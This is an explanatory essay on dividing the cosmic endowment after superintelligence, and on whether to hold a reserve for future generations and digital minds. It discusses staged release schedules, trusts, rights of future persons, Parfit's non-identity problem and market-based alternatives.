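# Reserving part of the universe for future generations and digital minds that do not yet exist

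## What would be held back, and for whom?

Writers on advanced AI have begun to ask how a civilisation should divide the resources of space once it has the technology to reach them. The simplest answer is to divide everything at once among the *present parties*, meaning the people, states and any AI systems with standing that exist at the time. Some writers instead propose handing out a first part soon and the rest later, in stages or *tranches*. The *reserve* is whatever the planners have not yet handed out and are keeping for later claimants.

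One question is whether a reserve should serve *future claimants*, meaning people not yet born and minds not yet made at the time of the first division. Philosophers have long argued about what the living owe to later generations, and much of that argument applies here. But the proposals about galaxies are few and recent, and most of them appeared in online supplements, blog posts and forum discussions.

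### The size of the endowment

The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts it at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars.

The estimate appears in a footnote to a policy paper and depends on some strong assumptions. Superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities, would have to lead within some years to von Neumann probes. These are spacecraft that travel between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light, build an industry from local material on arrival, and launch more probes. The observable universe would also have to be empty of other civilisations, and engineers would have to learn to turn whole star systems into habitats. Under these assumptions, the endowment could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives over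 the remaining life of the universe, or it could run about 10⁵⁸ or more human minds on computers.

A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests of its own. It could be an AI system or an emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain. The two population figures differ by a factor of 10²³, which is the main reason to expect that most future minds would be digital. Anyone who wanted a star to support as many minds as possible would run them on computers. Digital minds would also be easier to send on long journeys. Bostrom and colleagues mention digital storage as a way to put a human mind into suspended animation, which would help on a journey of millions of years. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the "effective AI population" is already growing about 25-fold a year,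 but that figure measures how much work AI systems can do, not how many beings with interests exist.

The figures 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸ are capacities, not forecasts, and they assume two competing uses of the same stars. If the owners preferred wilderness, or a small number of very lavish lives, the number of lives would be far below both figures.

It is also unsettled whether digital minds would have *moral status*, meaning that they would matter morally for their own sake. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think that some might be sentient or have other grounds for moral or political status, and that they may differ from humans in important ways, so present human norms would not always fit them. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against personhood for AI systems. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness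 unlikely, and that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, especially as these systems come to work in swarms.

That argument is about the AI systems of 2026, and Hoel and Aguirre do not dismiss artificial consciousness outright. A reserve that lasted even a century would outlast every AI system now running. Its planners would need to know whether any digital mind could ever have moral status, and neither paper rules that out.

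### Two ways to release it in stages

The staged schedule comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Near the end, superintelligent systems help governments plan the settlement of space.

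Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took this material out of the main scenario because they worried policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange. The team moved the details to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance, which the project files under "Speculative Analysis".

A critic of the scenario brought the schedule to a wider audience in one line of a forum post. According to the post, the supplement raises the idea of releasing a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after 100 years, another after 1,000, and further tenths later. It gives no dates for the later releases. If each later date is ten times the one before, the fourth tenth would be released after 10,000 years, the fifth after 100,000, and the tenth and last after ten billion, compared with the universe's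 current age of about 13.8 billion years.

A planner could also release a tenth of what remains at each stage, rather than a tenth of the original endowment. The tranches would then shrink from 10% of the endowment to 9%, 8.1% and so on. After *n* stages, a fraction 0.9ⁿ of the endowment would still be in reserve, and in theory this never reaches zero.

| Stage | Date | Reserve left if each stage releases a tenth of the whole | Reserve left if each stage releases a tenth of the remainder |
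|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | now | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 100 years | 80% | 81% |
| 3 | 1,000 years | 70% | 73% |
| 5 | 100,000 years | 50% | 59% |
| 7 | 10 million years | 30% | 48% |
| 10 | 10 billion years | 0% | 35% |

For the first thousand years, the two rules are almost the same. They diverge noticeably only over periods longer than humans have existed, so a planner who cares mainly about the next few dozen generations has little reason to prefer one to the other.

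Both rules determine when resources leave the reserve, but not who receives them. This omission matters because Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that, soon after superintelligence arrives, ageing and local accidents will no longer limit human lifespans. People alive at the first division might then still be alive when the second and third tranches are released. If they could claim a full share each time, a staged release would give the present parties their resources in instalments and might leave very little for newcomers.

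The critic suggests a different scheme, described as the product of a few minutes' thought. It would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell to some future competition or civic process. This is meant to prevent the distribution of wealth when advanced AI arrives from becoming permanent inequality. The critic also points out that repeated rounds let people correct the mistakes of one round before the next.

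The two schemes differ enormously in the size of their first release, though the critic describes them as similar. A tenth of the endowment is 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ stars, or roughly ten million to a billion stars for each of eight billion people. Space near the Sun contains roughly four stars per thousand cubic light-years, so a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years holds something like ten or twenty million stars, or one for every several hundred people. That is less than a ten-billionth of the endowment, even on the low estimate, so a shell scheme of this kind would hold back practically everything.

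It would also be lumpy. The Milky Way is a thin disc with mostly empty space beyond it, so many shells would contain next to nothing, while one that cut through the Andromeda galaxy would contain billions of stars. And there would be a great many rounds: a reach of one billion light-years takes a million shells. The critic sets no dates for them, though the speed of light supplies a minimum. No probe from Earth could enter the second shell for a thousand years, or the third for two thousand, which leaves some time to argue about who should own them. (The probes would have to leave long before they arrived, so the argument could not run for the whole of that time without delaying settlement.)

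Neither scheme makes the living wait for everything, and one argument for giving them something early is based on fairness. Bostrom and colleagues observe that developing superintelligence exposes every human being to some risk of destruction, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. This entitlement extends to at least everyone alive during the dangerous transition.

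The argument does not show how large the early part should be. The arithmetic suggests that a small part could meet ordinary material needs. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output would pay everyone alive in 2018 a basic income of $40,000 a year, and that much growth would not require anyone to leave the solar system.

### What "holding back" can mean

If the planners of the first division decide to hold back one galaxy, they can choose from at least three quite different arrangements. The discussion of staged release tends not to distinguish between them.

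They could leave the galaxy without an owner. Nobody may settle it until some later body decides what to do with it. That body may do as it likes, including sharing the galaxy among newcomers, auctioning it, or giving it to the people who received the first tranche. Future claimants have a chance at a share but no right to one. The critic's shells work this way, and the tenths in the AI 2040 schedule appear to as well.

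Even if we owe future claimants nothing, an ownerless reserve can be defended on the grounds that later decisions will be better informed. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has a section on keeping options open and lists space governance and the rights of AI systems among the matters still to work out.

The planners could instead put the galaxy in trust. A trustee would take title immediately and hold the galaxy for a class of beneficiaries described in the trust deed, such as "everyone who comes into existence after the first division". Family trusts already do this for grandchildren not yet born. A trust would give future claimants more than a chance, because a trustee who gave the galaxy to the present parties would be in breach, and a *proxy*, someone whose job is to speak for those who cannot yet speak,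 could object on their behalf.

The drawback of a trust is that its drafters must define the class of beneficiaries now, using only what they know about digital minds. They must decide, for example, whether it includes an emulation of a person who already received a share, or an AI system that one of the present parties builds in order to claim one. If the reserve has no owner, these questions can be left to people who will know more. The two reasons for having a reserve therefore conflict. Anyone who wants better-informed decisions will want the later body to have broad discretion, while anyone who thinks future claimants are owed a share will want to limit it.

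The last arrangement gives the galaxy to a party that exists now, on condition that the owner passes resources on. This is not strictly a reserve, because everything has an owner from the start and some of the owners have a duty. The owner can start using the galaxy immediately, but it is hard to specify what they must pass on. A tenant who farms a field for life can leave the soil about as good as it was, whereas a star burns its fuel only once, and the energy a computer uses cannot be recovered. One owner might pass on half of the stars untouched, while another passes on all of them with half their fuel gone, along with a thriving society and a great store of knowledge. Whether the second owner has met the condition depends on whether the duty is to pass on raw resources or the means of living well, and the planners would have to decide which before the first owner took possession.

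### Three kinds of claimant

The phrase "future generations" suggests people who will exist whatever the planners decide, so that the decision affects only how much is left for them. This is true of some future claimants, such as babies born in the months after the first division, because their parents conceived them before the decision could affect anyone's life.

The group is small, though, and soon stops gaining members. Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive, and a division of the cosmic endowment would change people's incomes, careers, marriages and homes all over the world. After a few generations, there might be nobody alive who would also have existed under a different division. There would still be people on Earth with needs, and a planner can intend a reserve for whoever they turn out to be.

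Most future people depend on the division more strongly, because it affects how many of them exist as well as who they are. A galaxy given to a community that wants large families may one day hold an enormous population, while the same galaxy would hold nobody if it went to a society that wanted to preserve it as wilderness. The galaxy's residents can't complain that a different division would have treated them better, because under a different division they would never have lived. This is a version of the *non-identity problem*, the puzzle that a choice that determines who will exist seems to wrong none of the people it brings about.

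Nearly all of the estimated 10³⁵ possible biological lives would be lived around distant stars, and only if somebody receives those stars and chooses to fill them. The number of future claimants therefore depends on how the stars are divided, so a planner cannot count the claimants first and then work out a fair share for each.

With digital minds, the dependence becomes deliberate. Parents choose roughly when to have a child and very little else about it, while the maker of a digital mind might choose what it wants, how much it needs and how many copies of it to run. The maker might even design a *super-beneficiary*, a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. Digital minds would be future claimants like any others if they have moral status, and going by the capacity figures, they could outnumber all the rest. But somebody decides to make each of them,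 and if a trust promised an equal share to every mind in existence when the next tranche was released, each present party would have a reason to make as many minds as it could before then.

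## Can someone who does not exist yet be owed a share?

Suppose the present parties sign a treaty on a Monday that divides every reachable galaxy among people alive that day. A girl is born on Tuesday. If she had been born two days earlier, an equal division would have given her at least a hundred million stars. Instead she gets none, and there are no unowned stars left for her to claim.

This looks unfair, but several philosophers have defended a principle that implies the treaty did not violate her rights, because she had none when the parties signed it. They were writing about coal, clean water and nuclear waste, so their argument needs some adjustment before it applies to galaxies.

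### No one to hold the claim

Richard De George and, later, Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek gave the standard argument that future people have no rights. In *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time* (2017), Griffith reduces it to two premises: future people do not exist, and whatever does not exist cannot have rights. De George thought this followed from the present tense of the verb "to have". Beckerman and Pasek accept that if someone sets a bomb to explode in 200 years, it will harm many people but the bomber will not have violated their rights, since they had none when the bomber planted it.

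They still agree that people today should take account of later people's interests, but they deny that those interests have the force of rights, which can override what the living prefer. On their view, a reserve would be a humanitarian gift to newcomers, not something newcomers could demand as a matter of justice.

The same writers also argue that nobody can have a right to something that is impossible to provide. If Billy destroys a toy, Tommy may deserve compensation, but he can't have a right to the toy itself. Beckerman and Pasek think that later generations likewise have no right to oil or coal that earlier generations have burned. De George holds that a being has a right only to goods that were available when its parents conceived it.

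De George's test favours the girl. Her parents conceived her about nine months before the signing, when nobody owned the galaxies. Unlike Billy, the treaty destroyed nothing. Every galaxy still exists on Tuesday, and its owner could hand over part of it. The comparison with the toy fits only stars whose energy an owner has already used.

She is also an easy case because she was in the womb on Monday, so she may already have existed. The objection is stronger in the case of a man born 300 years after the treaty.

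### Rights that wait for their holder

The American philosopher Feinberg answered the objection in a 1974 essay on the rights of animals and unborn generations. He argued that only a being with interests can have rights, because a right protects its holder's interests. A car needs petrol, but running out does not harm the car because it has no interests. A fetus is different because it will have interests later. The law already allows an unborn child to have property, and Feinberg described such rights as placeholders for the rights the child will hold after birth. They lapse if the child dies before birth.

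He extends this to distant generations. We don't know who will live here in five centuries, but they will want living space, fertile soil and fresh air, and we can already damage all three. Similarly, if we see blurry human figures in the distance, we have a duty not to throw bombs at them, even if we don't know who they are or how many there are.

All these rights are conditional on the holder coming into existence, and Feinberg finds no right to come into existence. He imagines all of humanity voluntarily agreeing to have no more children. He thinks this would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights, because the people who might have complained would never exist.

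Conditional rights answer De George. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that an act today can violate a right that someone will have later. The bomb's victims need to have rights only when it explodes, not when the bomber sets the timer. Griffith reaches a similar conclusion through eternalism, the theory that past, present and future things are equally real. For an eternalist, the man born in 300 years exists at a later date much as a person in another city exists at another place, so he has rights at his date while the signatories have duties at theirs. The conditional-rights reply is simpler because it does not depend on this theory of time.

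Some theories of rights still exclude him. On the *will theory*, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, including the power to enforce or waive it. A person born long after the signatories are dead has no such control. On the *interest theory*, he has a right if his interests are weighty enough to place others under a duty. The will theory has trouble with the girl too, since a newborn can't enforce or waive anything, and most people think newborns have rights.

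The problem also looks different if superintelligence greatly extends lives. Campos, in *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, objects that by the time a future person holds a right, the people who had the original duty are gone, so any duty to protect or compensate her seems to fall on someone else. That is usually true in debates about climate or debt, but the people who allocated the galaxies might still be alive and still own them in 300 years.

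Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, has a different objection to rights that begin only at birth, which is that they make whether someone is wronged depend on luck. Suppose the signatories keep everything, but 200 years later one of the owners decides to provide generously for all newcomers. The man born a century after that lacks nothing. If the signatories could wrong him only by violating a right he later holds, it seems they never wronged him. Floris thinks people who ignore future claims do wrong at the time, however things turn out. He therefore gives moral status now to "expected persons", future people who are sufficiently likely to exist.

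That status is lower than that of the living. Floris argues that being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, so actual personhood counts for more. When the interests are equally weighty, the living come first, but a serious interest of future people can still outweigh a trivial one of present people. This ranking would disadvantage future claimants only slightly in a division of space. A very small part of the endowment could meet the material needs of everyone alive, so most of what the present parties gave up for a reserve would be luxuries.

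Floris faces a harder question when the treaty itself changes how likely people are to exist. The signatories could prevent most claims from arising by giving the galaxies to people who will keep them as wilderness. If, as Feinberg argues, nobody has a right to be born, this would wrong no one.

Other writers would give claims less weight the further in the future they arise. Economists often discount later benefits at a fixed annual rate, but Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, points out that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He finds this indefensible. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, give other reasons to care less about later well-being. One is that later people may never exist. At the 0.1% annual risk of extinction that the economist Nicholas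 Stern assumed, humanity has only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Another is that we have special duties to the people around us. A third is that later people will probably be richer, so it may be unfair to ask poorer people to make sacrifices for them. But this third reason holds only if growth reaches the newcomers, and a person born after the treaty could have advanced technology but no matter or energy to use it on.

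Taking resources first and giving newcomers their share later could also weaken the newcomers' claim to it. Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, imagines two groups that share 300 units of a resource over three generations. Each generation of each group is entitled to 50 units and needs 25 to meet its basic needs. The first generation of one group takes 100. If each group's middle generation then takes 50, only 50 units remain for both groups in the last generation. The group that never took too much was entitled to all 50, but if it insisted on them, the other group's last generation would have nothing, though its members did nothing wrong. Truccone-Borgogno concludes that changed circumstances can cancel part of the original claim, although compensation may still be due. This gives planners a reason to hold a share back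 from the start, since innocent people may depend on it by the time anyone tries to recover it.

### Who would have been born anyway?

The girl born on Tuesday has an advantage over almost everyone who comes after her. Because her parents had already conceived her, she would have existed with or without the treaty. The man born 300 years later would not, and this exposes his claim to the non-identity problem. Parfit's argument runs as follows:

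1. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so a policy that changes when couples conceive also changes who is born. Even small disturbances can do this: in Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*'s example, the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.
2. After a century or two, probably nobody alive would also have been born under a different policy.
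3. If the people who do exist have lives worth living, the policy is not worse for them than the alternative, in which they would never have lived.
4. If a choice can be wrong only when it is worse for someone, then the policy was not wrong, even if everyone after the first two centuries is much poorer than other people would have been.

Under the treaty, the man rents a small habitat, owns no stars and is glad to be alive. If the parties had kept a reserve, a different person would have been born instead, perhaps with a star system of his own. So neither the man nor anyone else alive in his century can say that a reserve would have made them better off.

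Parfit contrasts two catastrophes that kill and injure thousands of people two centuries from now. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so his laziness is worse for them. In the other, a community chooses a risky energy policy that raises living standards and also changes who is born. The victims have lives worth living and would not have existed under the safe policy. The girl is like the technician's victims, and the man is like the people who owe their lives to the risky policy.

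The problem is especially awkward for rights because, as Campos explains, respecting the man's right to a share would have meant that he never existed. And if he is glad to have been born, he can seem to have waived any right the treaty violated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes that inference, since someone can have a legitimate complaint about a decision without wishing it undone. Some philosophers, including David Boonin, accept the conclusion of Parfit's argument, but Parfit himself rejects its premise that a wrong needs a victim.

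However, the argument protects only the signing of the treaty, which came before the man's conception and helped determine who would be born. It does not cover what the owners do once he exists. By then they still hold nearly all the galaxies, and nothing they decide can change whether he was born. If they refuse to share, he can complain that they left him worse off than he would have been if they had shared, though whether they owe him anything is a further question. The only energy they can no longer share is what they have already used, which is why the problem is more damaging for oil than for galaxies.

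### Complaints that do not need a loser

Philosophers who think the signing itself was wrong have to explain why, if it made nobody worse off. Their explanations would justify quite different reserves.

An impersonal principle compares outcomes regardless of whom they are worse for. Parfit supports this approach with a choice between two medical programmes. One treats a condition in pregnant women that would otherwise handicap the children they are carrying. The other warns women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have a different, healthy child. Each programme would mean 1,000 fewer handicapped children a year. Only cancelling the first programme would be worse for particular children, yet Parfit is inclined to judge the two equally worthwhile. He proposes that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those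 who live are worse off than those who would have lived in the other outcome.

On that principle, a treaty that leaves newcomers poor is worse than one that leaves the same number of newcomers comfortable. The reserve would be a way to bring about a better future, and no newcomer would have a personal title to any of it. But Parfit restricts his principle to cases where the number of people stays the same, and a division of space changes how many people live, possibly by many orders of magnitude. He calls the broader theory that would cover the other cases "Theory X", but does not supply it. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) discusses "existential benefits", the idea that someone can benefit from being brought into existence. On this idea, a planner could object that the treaty gives the people who come to exist a smaller benefit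 than a reserve would have given others.

A different approach broadens the definition of harm. We usually say an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise be. On a threshold account, an act can also harm someone by causing her to exist in a condition below some minimum, even if she would not have existed otherwise. The treaty then harms the man if it leaves him below that minimum.

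The planners would have to hold back enough to keep every newcomer above the threshold, and perhaps nothing more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this account with the example of a thief who steals a new convertible from a rich man's mansion. The owner remains far above any plausible minimum, so on a pure threshold account the theft does not harm him. One can repair the account by also counting it as harm to leave someone worse off than that same person would otherwise have been. This covers the rich man and the girl, but not the man born in 300 years if he lives comfortably above the minimum while the signatories' families own a hundred million stars each. Anyone who thinks this man deserves more than a minimum needs a principle of fair division, such as those of John Rawls or the left-libertarians.

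The remaining approach attaches claims to a position, whoever comes to occupy it. A government can owe the next holder of an office a salary before anyone knows who will win the election, and the winner keeps that claim even though a different campaign would have produced a different winner. Rahul Kumar, whose account Floris adopts, argues that what we owe a person depends on her being a person, not on which person she is. FitzPatrick, in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations* (2007), also argues that the rights of future people can bind us despite the non-identity problem.

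This fits a trust for "everyone who comes into existence after the first division" very well. The man would have to show only that he is one of the beneficiaries and that the people responsible for the galaxies failed to set aside what the beneficiaries were owed. He would not have to show that the treaty made him worse off.

Parfit considered a related argument and was not satisfied with it. He imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now, and gives him a poor start in life, when she could have waited and given a later child a better one. We might tell her that waiting would be better for "her child", meaning whichever child she has. Parfit accepts that this can be true, but once the baby is born, her decision was not worse for *him*. The objection to her decision therefore relies on a new principle, which still needs a defence. A defender of position-based claims can agree,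 and say that the new principle concerns what people are due, not whether anyone is made worse off. The remaining disagreement is about whether someone can complain of receiving too little when the only way to give "him" more was to have a different child instead.

Places in a galaxy are also not fixed in number the way offices are, so a promise to future residents has to be conditional. If a place is filled, its occupant gets a share, but the promise gives no reason to fill the place.

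### Creating people and providing for them

Arguments for a reserve sometimes confuse the claim that we should create future minds with the claim that we should leave resources for any who come to exist. A couple can stay childless without wronging anybody, but if they have a child they must look after her. Someone could similarly accept the second claim about future minds without accepting the first.

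The answer depends largely on how one values new lives. On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it, so an extra happy life makes the world better. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, leaving a galaxy empty is no loss to the people who might have lived there.

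Many people also accept an asymmetry about having children. Prospective parents have no duty to create a child merely because the child would be happy, but they do have a duty not to create one who would be miserable. The second duty is hard to justify on a strict person-affecting view, because if we can't compare a life with never existing, we can't say that a miserable child is worse off for having been born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker version that avoids the comparison. On that version, we judge an act only by what it does to the people who actually come to exist, which allows for a threshold of harm.

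To see how these views differ, suppose the planners face four possible outcomes. The present parties are equally well off in all four, and a million newcomers come to exist in three. The well-being scores are invented. A life scored above zero is worth living, and a newcomer needs a score of 20 to reach a decent minimum.

| Outcome | Well-being of each newcomer | Total view | Strict person-affecting view with the asymmetry added | Claims conditional on existing, with a decent minimum |
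|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody new exists | none | third best | acceptable | acceptable |
| Newcomers find a reserve | 50 | best | acceptable | acceptable |
| Newcomers find little, but their lives are worth living | 5 | second best | acceptable | wrongs them |
| Newcomers are miserable | −5 | worst | wrong | wrongs them |

The last column shows that we can have a duty to provide for future people without a duty to create them. Under that duty alone, an empty future is permissible, as in Feinberg's childless pact, but a future in which people arrive to find too little left for them is wrong. The total view ranks the future with people above the empty one. So someone can also believe we should create future minds without believing that each of them must get a decent share.

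Under the total view, a reserve is only a means to greater total wellbeing. If one of the present parties would fill a galaxy with flourishing people sooner than a later body would, an advocate of this view would give the galaxy to that party. The advocate would support a reserve if newcomers were likely to use the resources better, but would count every year that usable stars sat idle as a loss.

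A strict person-affecting view supports reserving very little at signing, because it covers only people who already exist and the few newcomers who would exist under any division. Adding the asymmetry also gives the planners reason to prevent miserable lives, which they could do by keeping emergency resources for newcomers or by restricting who may create new minds. Neither measure would require reserving galaxies for a large, happy population.

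Conditional claims support more than that, because people will almost certainly go on having children. Feinberg thought our descendants were as certain to exist as a fetus already in the womb. That was reasonable for people on Earth, but it is less clear that anyone will live in a galaxy that nobody has yet decided to settle. Planners might keep a share there in case people come, which they could release if nobody does.

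### When the claimant might have no interests

A planner has to ask both whether digital minds will exist and whether they will have moral status. Feinberg's account can cover both conditions. On his view, having interests requires wants, and wants require something like beliefs. He thought mindless things had no more claim on us than a wall that needs painting. If digital minds turn out to be mindless in this sense, nobody owes them a share, however many there are.

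It isn't obvious whether a digital mind would have to be conscious to be owed a share. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, but they note that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. If preferences are just states that help to explain goal-directed behaviour, a digital mind could have them. Feinberg wrote of *conscious* wants, so a system that pursued goals without any experience would be a hard case for him.

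The expected number of claimants is a poor guide to how much to reserve. Suppose a planner expects ten billion digital minds of a certain kind and thinks there is a 10% chance that such minds have moral status. The expected number of claimants is one billion, but the real number is either zero or ten billion. A reserve designed for one billion would be far too large or far too small, so it would be better to delay part of the decision until people know more.

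The non-identity problem rests on facts about human conception, so it also changes for some digital minds. A developer who had saved the complete design of a digital mind before the treaty could run it however the universe was divided. If that mind later found nothing left, it might truthfully say that it would have existed anyway and that a reserve would have made it better off. Its complaint would be like that of the girl born on Tuesday. Most digital minds would probably not be in this position, since their makers would design them after the division, with money and purposes that the division had shaped. It is also not always clear when a new mind is a new person. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be another person or another instance of the original.

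Even a strict person-affecting view would not reserve all resources for humans. Digital minds that already exist when resources are first divided may have moral status, and more hardware could let them think faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such a mind might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It could therefore benefit from an enormous share even if no one created any new minds.

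"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" warns that failing to respect the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, while a naive attempt to respect them could be disastrous for humanity. Giving digital minds a claim that holds only if they have interests avoids part of this dilemma. If they turn out to have none, planners could release the reserved galaxies to others, and the only loss would be the delay in using them. If planners had instead given everything away on the assumption that digital minds do not matter, and that assumption proved wrong, they would have to take galaxies back from their owners.

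## Why not let the living own everything and provide for newcomers?

A duty to provide for future people does not by itself require a reserve. Parents have to feed and educate their children, but they don't have to set aside a house for each child before conception. The living could divide every reachable galaxy among themselves and provide for whoever came later through gifts, wages and taxes, as most countries already do with land.

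The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib give the fullest defence of this approach in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They argue that markets governed by democracies are the best way to run even a civilisation that spans much of the reachable universe. Markets would move resources to people who could use them well, and democracies would tax the winners to help everyone else.

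### First owners and final owners

Several writers fear that whoever reaches the galaxies first will keep them forever. Forethought, for example, warns that a single country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent advantage by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system.

Goldstein and Salib think this fear repeats Karl Marx's mistake. Marx saw capital accumulating in a few hands and predicted a crisis, but wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today.

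Trade is part of their explanation. If one person owns a galaxy and another could make much better use of it, some price would leave both better off, so the owner sells. An owner who holds out for more risks losing everything, because high prices encourage others to invent substitutes. If a firm still gains too much market power, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

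The point about substitutes is weaker for galaxies than for oil. Engineers can replace one fuel with another, but every known use of a galaxy requires matter and energy. Better technology could make a given amount go further, but it can't increase the total available.

Goldstein and Salib also object to the main alternatives. If everyone owns a resource in common, they argue, each person has an incentive to overuse it and little incentive to improve it, though they acknowledge some communities manage shared resources well. If ownership is split very finely, a buyer who needs a million plots has to bargain with a million owners, any of whom can hold out. They think clear, individual, medium-sized holdings tend to work best, even if the first to arrive keep what they seize.

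These objections apply to some reserves more than others. A closed reserve stands idle, but it isn't overused. Promising every newcomer a separate plot would split ownership as finely as critics fear, but a trust could manage a whole galaxy as one block and pay its beneficiaries from the income.

One case for markets relies on two theorems of welfare economics. The first is that, without market failures such as monopoly or pollution, competitive trade leads to an outcome where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The second is that trade can reach any such outcome, given suitable starting holdings. Neither theorem implies anything about who should own what at the start. A world where one person owns every galaxy can be efficient in this sense, since that person might lose by giving any away.

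Goldstein and Salib accept that an efficient outcome can be bad for welfare, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. They would use taxes to correct this. A newcomer who starts with nothing needs something to sell, a gift or inheritance, or a government that can tax the owners. Whether a reserve is necessary depends largely on how well these sources of support would work once AI could do most jobs and owners no longer aged.

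### What a newcomer could sell

Trade changes what people own more easily than how much they own. Someone who sells a galaxy at a fair price gets something else of equal value. People born poor who became richer mostly did so by selling their labour, and AI may make that much harder.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, that AI would take over all work, including founding companies, and give everyone equally good investment advice. Everyone's capital would then grow at the same rate, so each person's share of total wealth would stay the same. A newcomer who starts with no wealth would still have none, however fast the economy grows.

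*Dos Capital* lists conditions under which inequality would keep growing without limit, until the most far-sighted investors owned galaxies. AI and robots would have to replace all labour, governments would have to avoid much redistribution, and everyone would have to respect private property indefinitely and on any scale. *On Owning Galaxies* questions the last condition and argues that expecting AI company shares to become tradable for galaxies shows a lack of imagination. If that scepticism is right, it also counts against a reserve, since a trust over a galaxy is a property right too.

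Goldstein and Salib question whether human labour would become worthless. Even if AI systems were better at every task, they might be so productive at the most valuable ones that hiring people for the rest would be worthwhile. Human wages could then rise as AI improved. But Goldstein and Salib add that wages would fall if AI labour were limited by a shortage of things that workers need to live.

That exception seems to cover most expected newcomers. A digital mind needs hardware and energy that an owner could use to run another AI worker instead. Unless the newcomer had a rare skill that nobody could copy, the owner would have little reason to pay it more than the cost of running it.

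The owners also might not go on trading with each other. Suppose two owners each want as many galaxies as possible, value the last galaxy as much as the first and do not mind how long they wait. Any exchange of galaxies that helps one of them then hurts the other, so the first division is final. Goldstein and Salib reply that such owners can still gain by specialising. One could work on propulsion while the other worked on turning matter into computers. The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so any time this saved would leave more for both.

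This is a good reason to expect trade to continue, but a weaker reason to expect newcomers to benefit. The gains from trade go to those who take part, and someone with no galaxy and no scarce skill has little to offer.

In AI 2040's epilogue, people can sell their claims to space, and some end up buying other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the forum post that suggested releasing space in shells, compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people took control within a decade. The post suggests banning any transfer of a person's share of space, including sales, loans secured on it and thousand-year leases. Bans on organ sales are a precedent, as are American rules that stop people from signing away their Social Security benefits.

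A ban would protect poor people alive at the first division from selling too cheaply, but it could be disastrous for anyone born later. A strict ban would stop owners from giving even a single star to their own children. An exception for gifts would solve this, but it would give people an incentive to disguise sales as gifts.

### Inheritance when nobody dies

Goldstein and Salib discuss the unborn as a case of market failure. Asset prices reflect the preferences of people alive to trade, who usually don't care about the distant future. Longer lives should help, because someone who expects to live for thousands of years has selfish reasons to protect the future.

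They concede that this may not help the unborn much, because a selfish owner would rather invest in private goods and keep all the gains. But they add that such an owner would also benefit from faster economic growth, and so might pay for new technology, which other people can use without using it up.

New technology would be valuable to newcomers who had resources to use it on. But a digital mind with free access to all of science would still need energy to run, and better technology might raise the price of that energy by giving energy owners more uses for it.

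Inheritance matters more for newcomers because it transfers the resources themselves. About one person in 130 now dies each year. If deaths were spread evenly among rich and poor, half of all property would pass to someone else in about 90 years. If medicine and backup copies reduced the risk of death to one in a million per year, this would take about 700,000 years.

Owners who never die could still make gifts, but ordinary family generosity would have very different results than it does when parents die. Suppose each person starts with 100 million stars and every couple has two children. If the parents die and leave everything to their children, each child gets 100 million stars, and so does each grandchild.

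Now suppose nobody dies, and each couple divides its stars equally among the two parents and two children. The children get 50 million stars each. If they do the same with their own children, the grandchildren get 25 million each. The 27th generation, born after roughly 800 years, gets less than one star each, while every founder still has 50 million. The population has grown only 28-fold, so an equal division would give everyone about 3.6 million stars. The last generation has far less than that because its members were born late.

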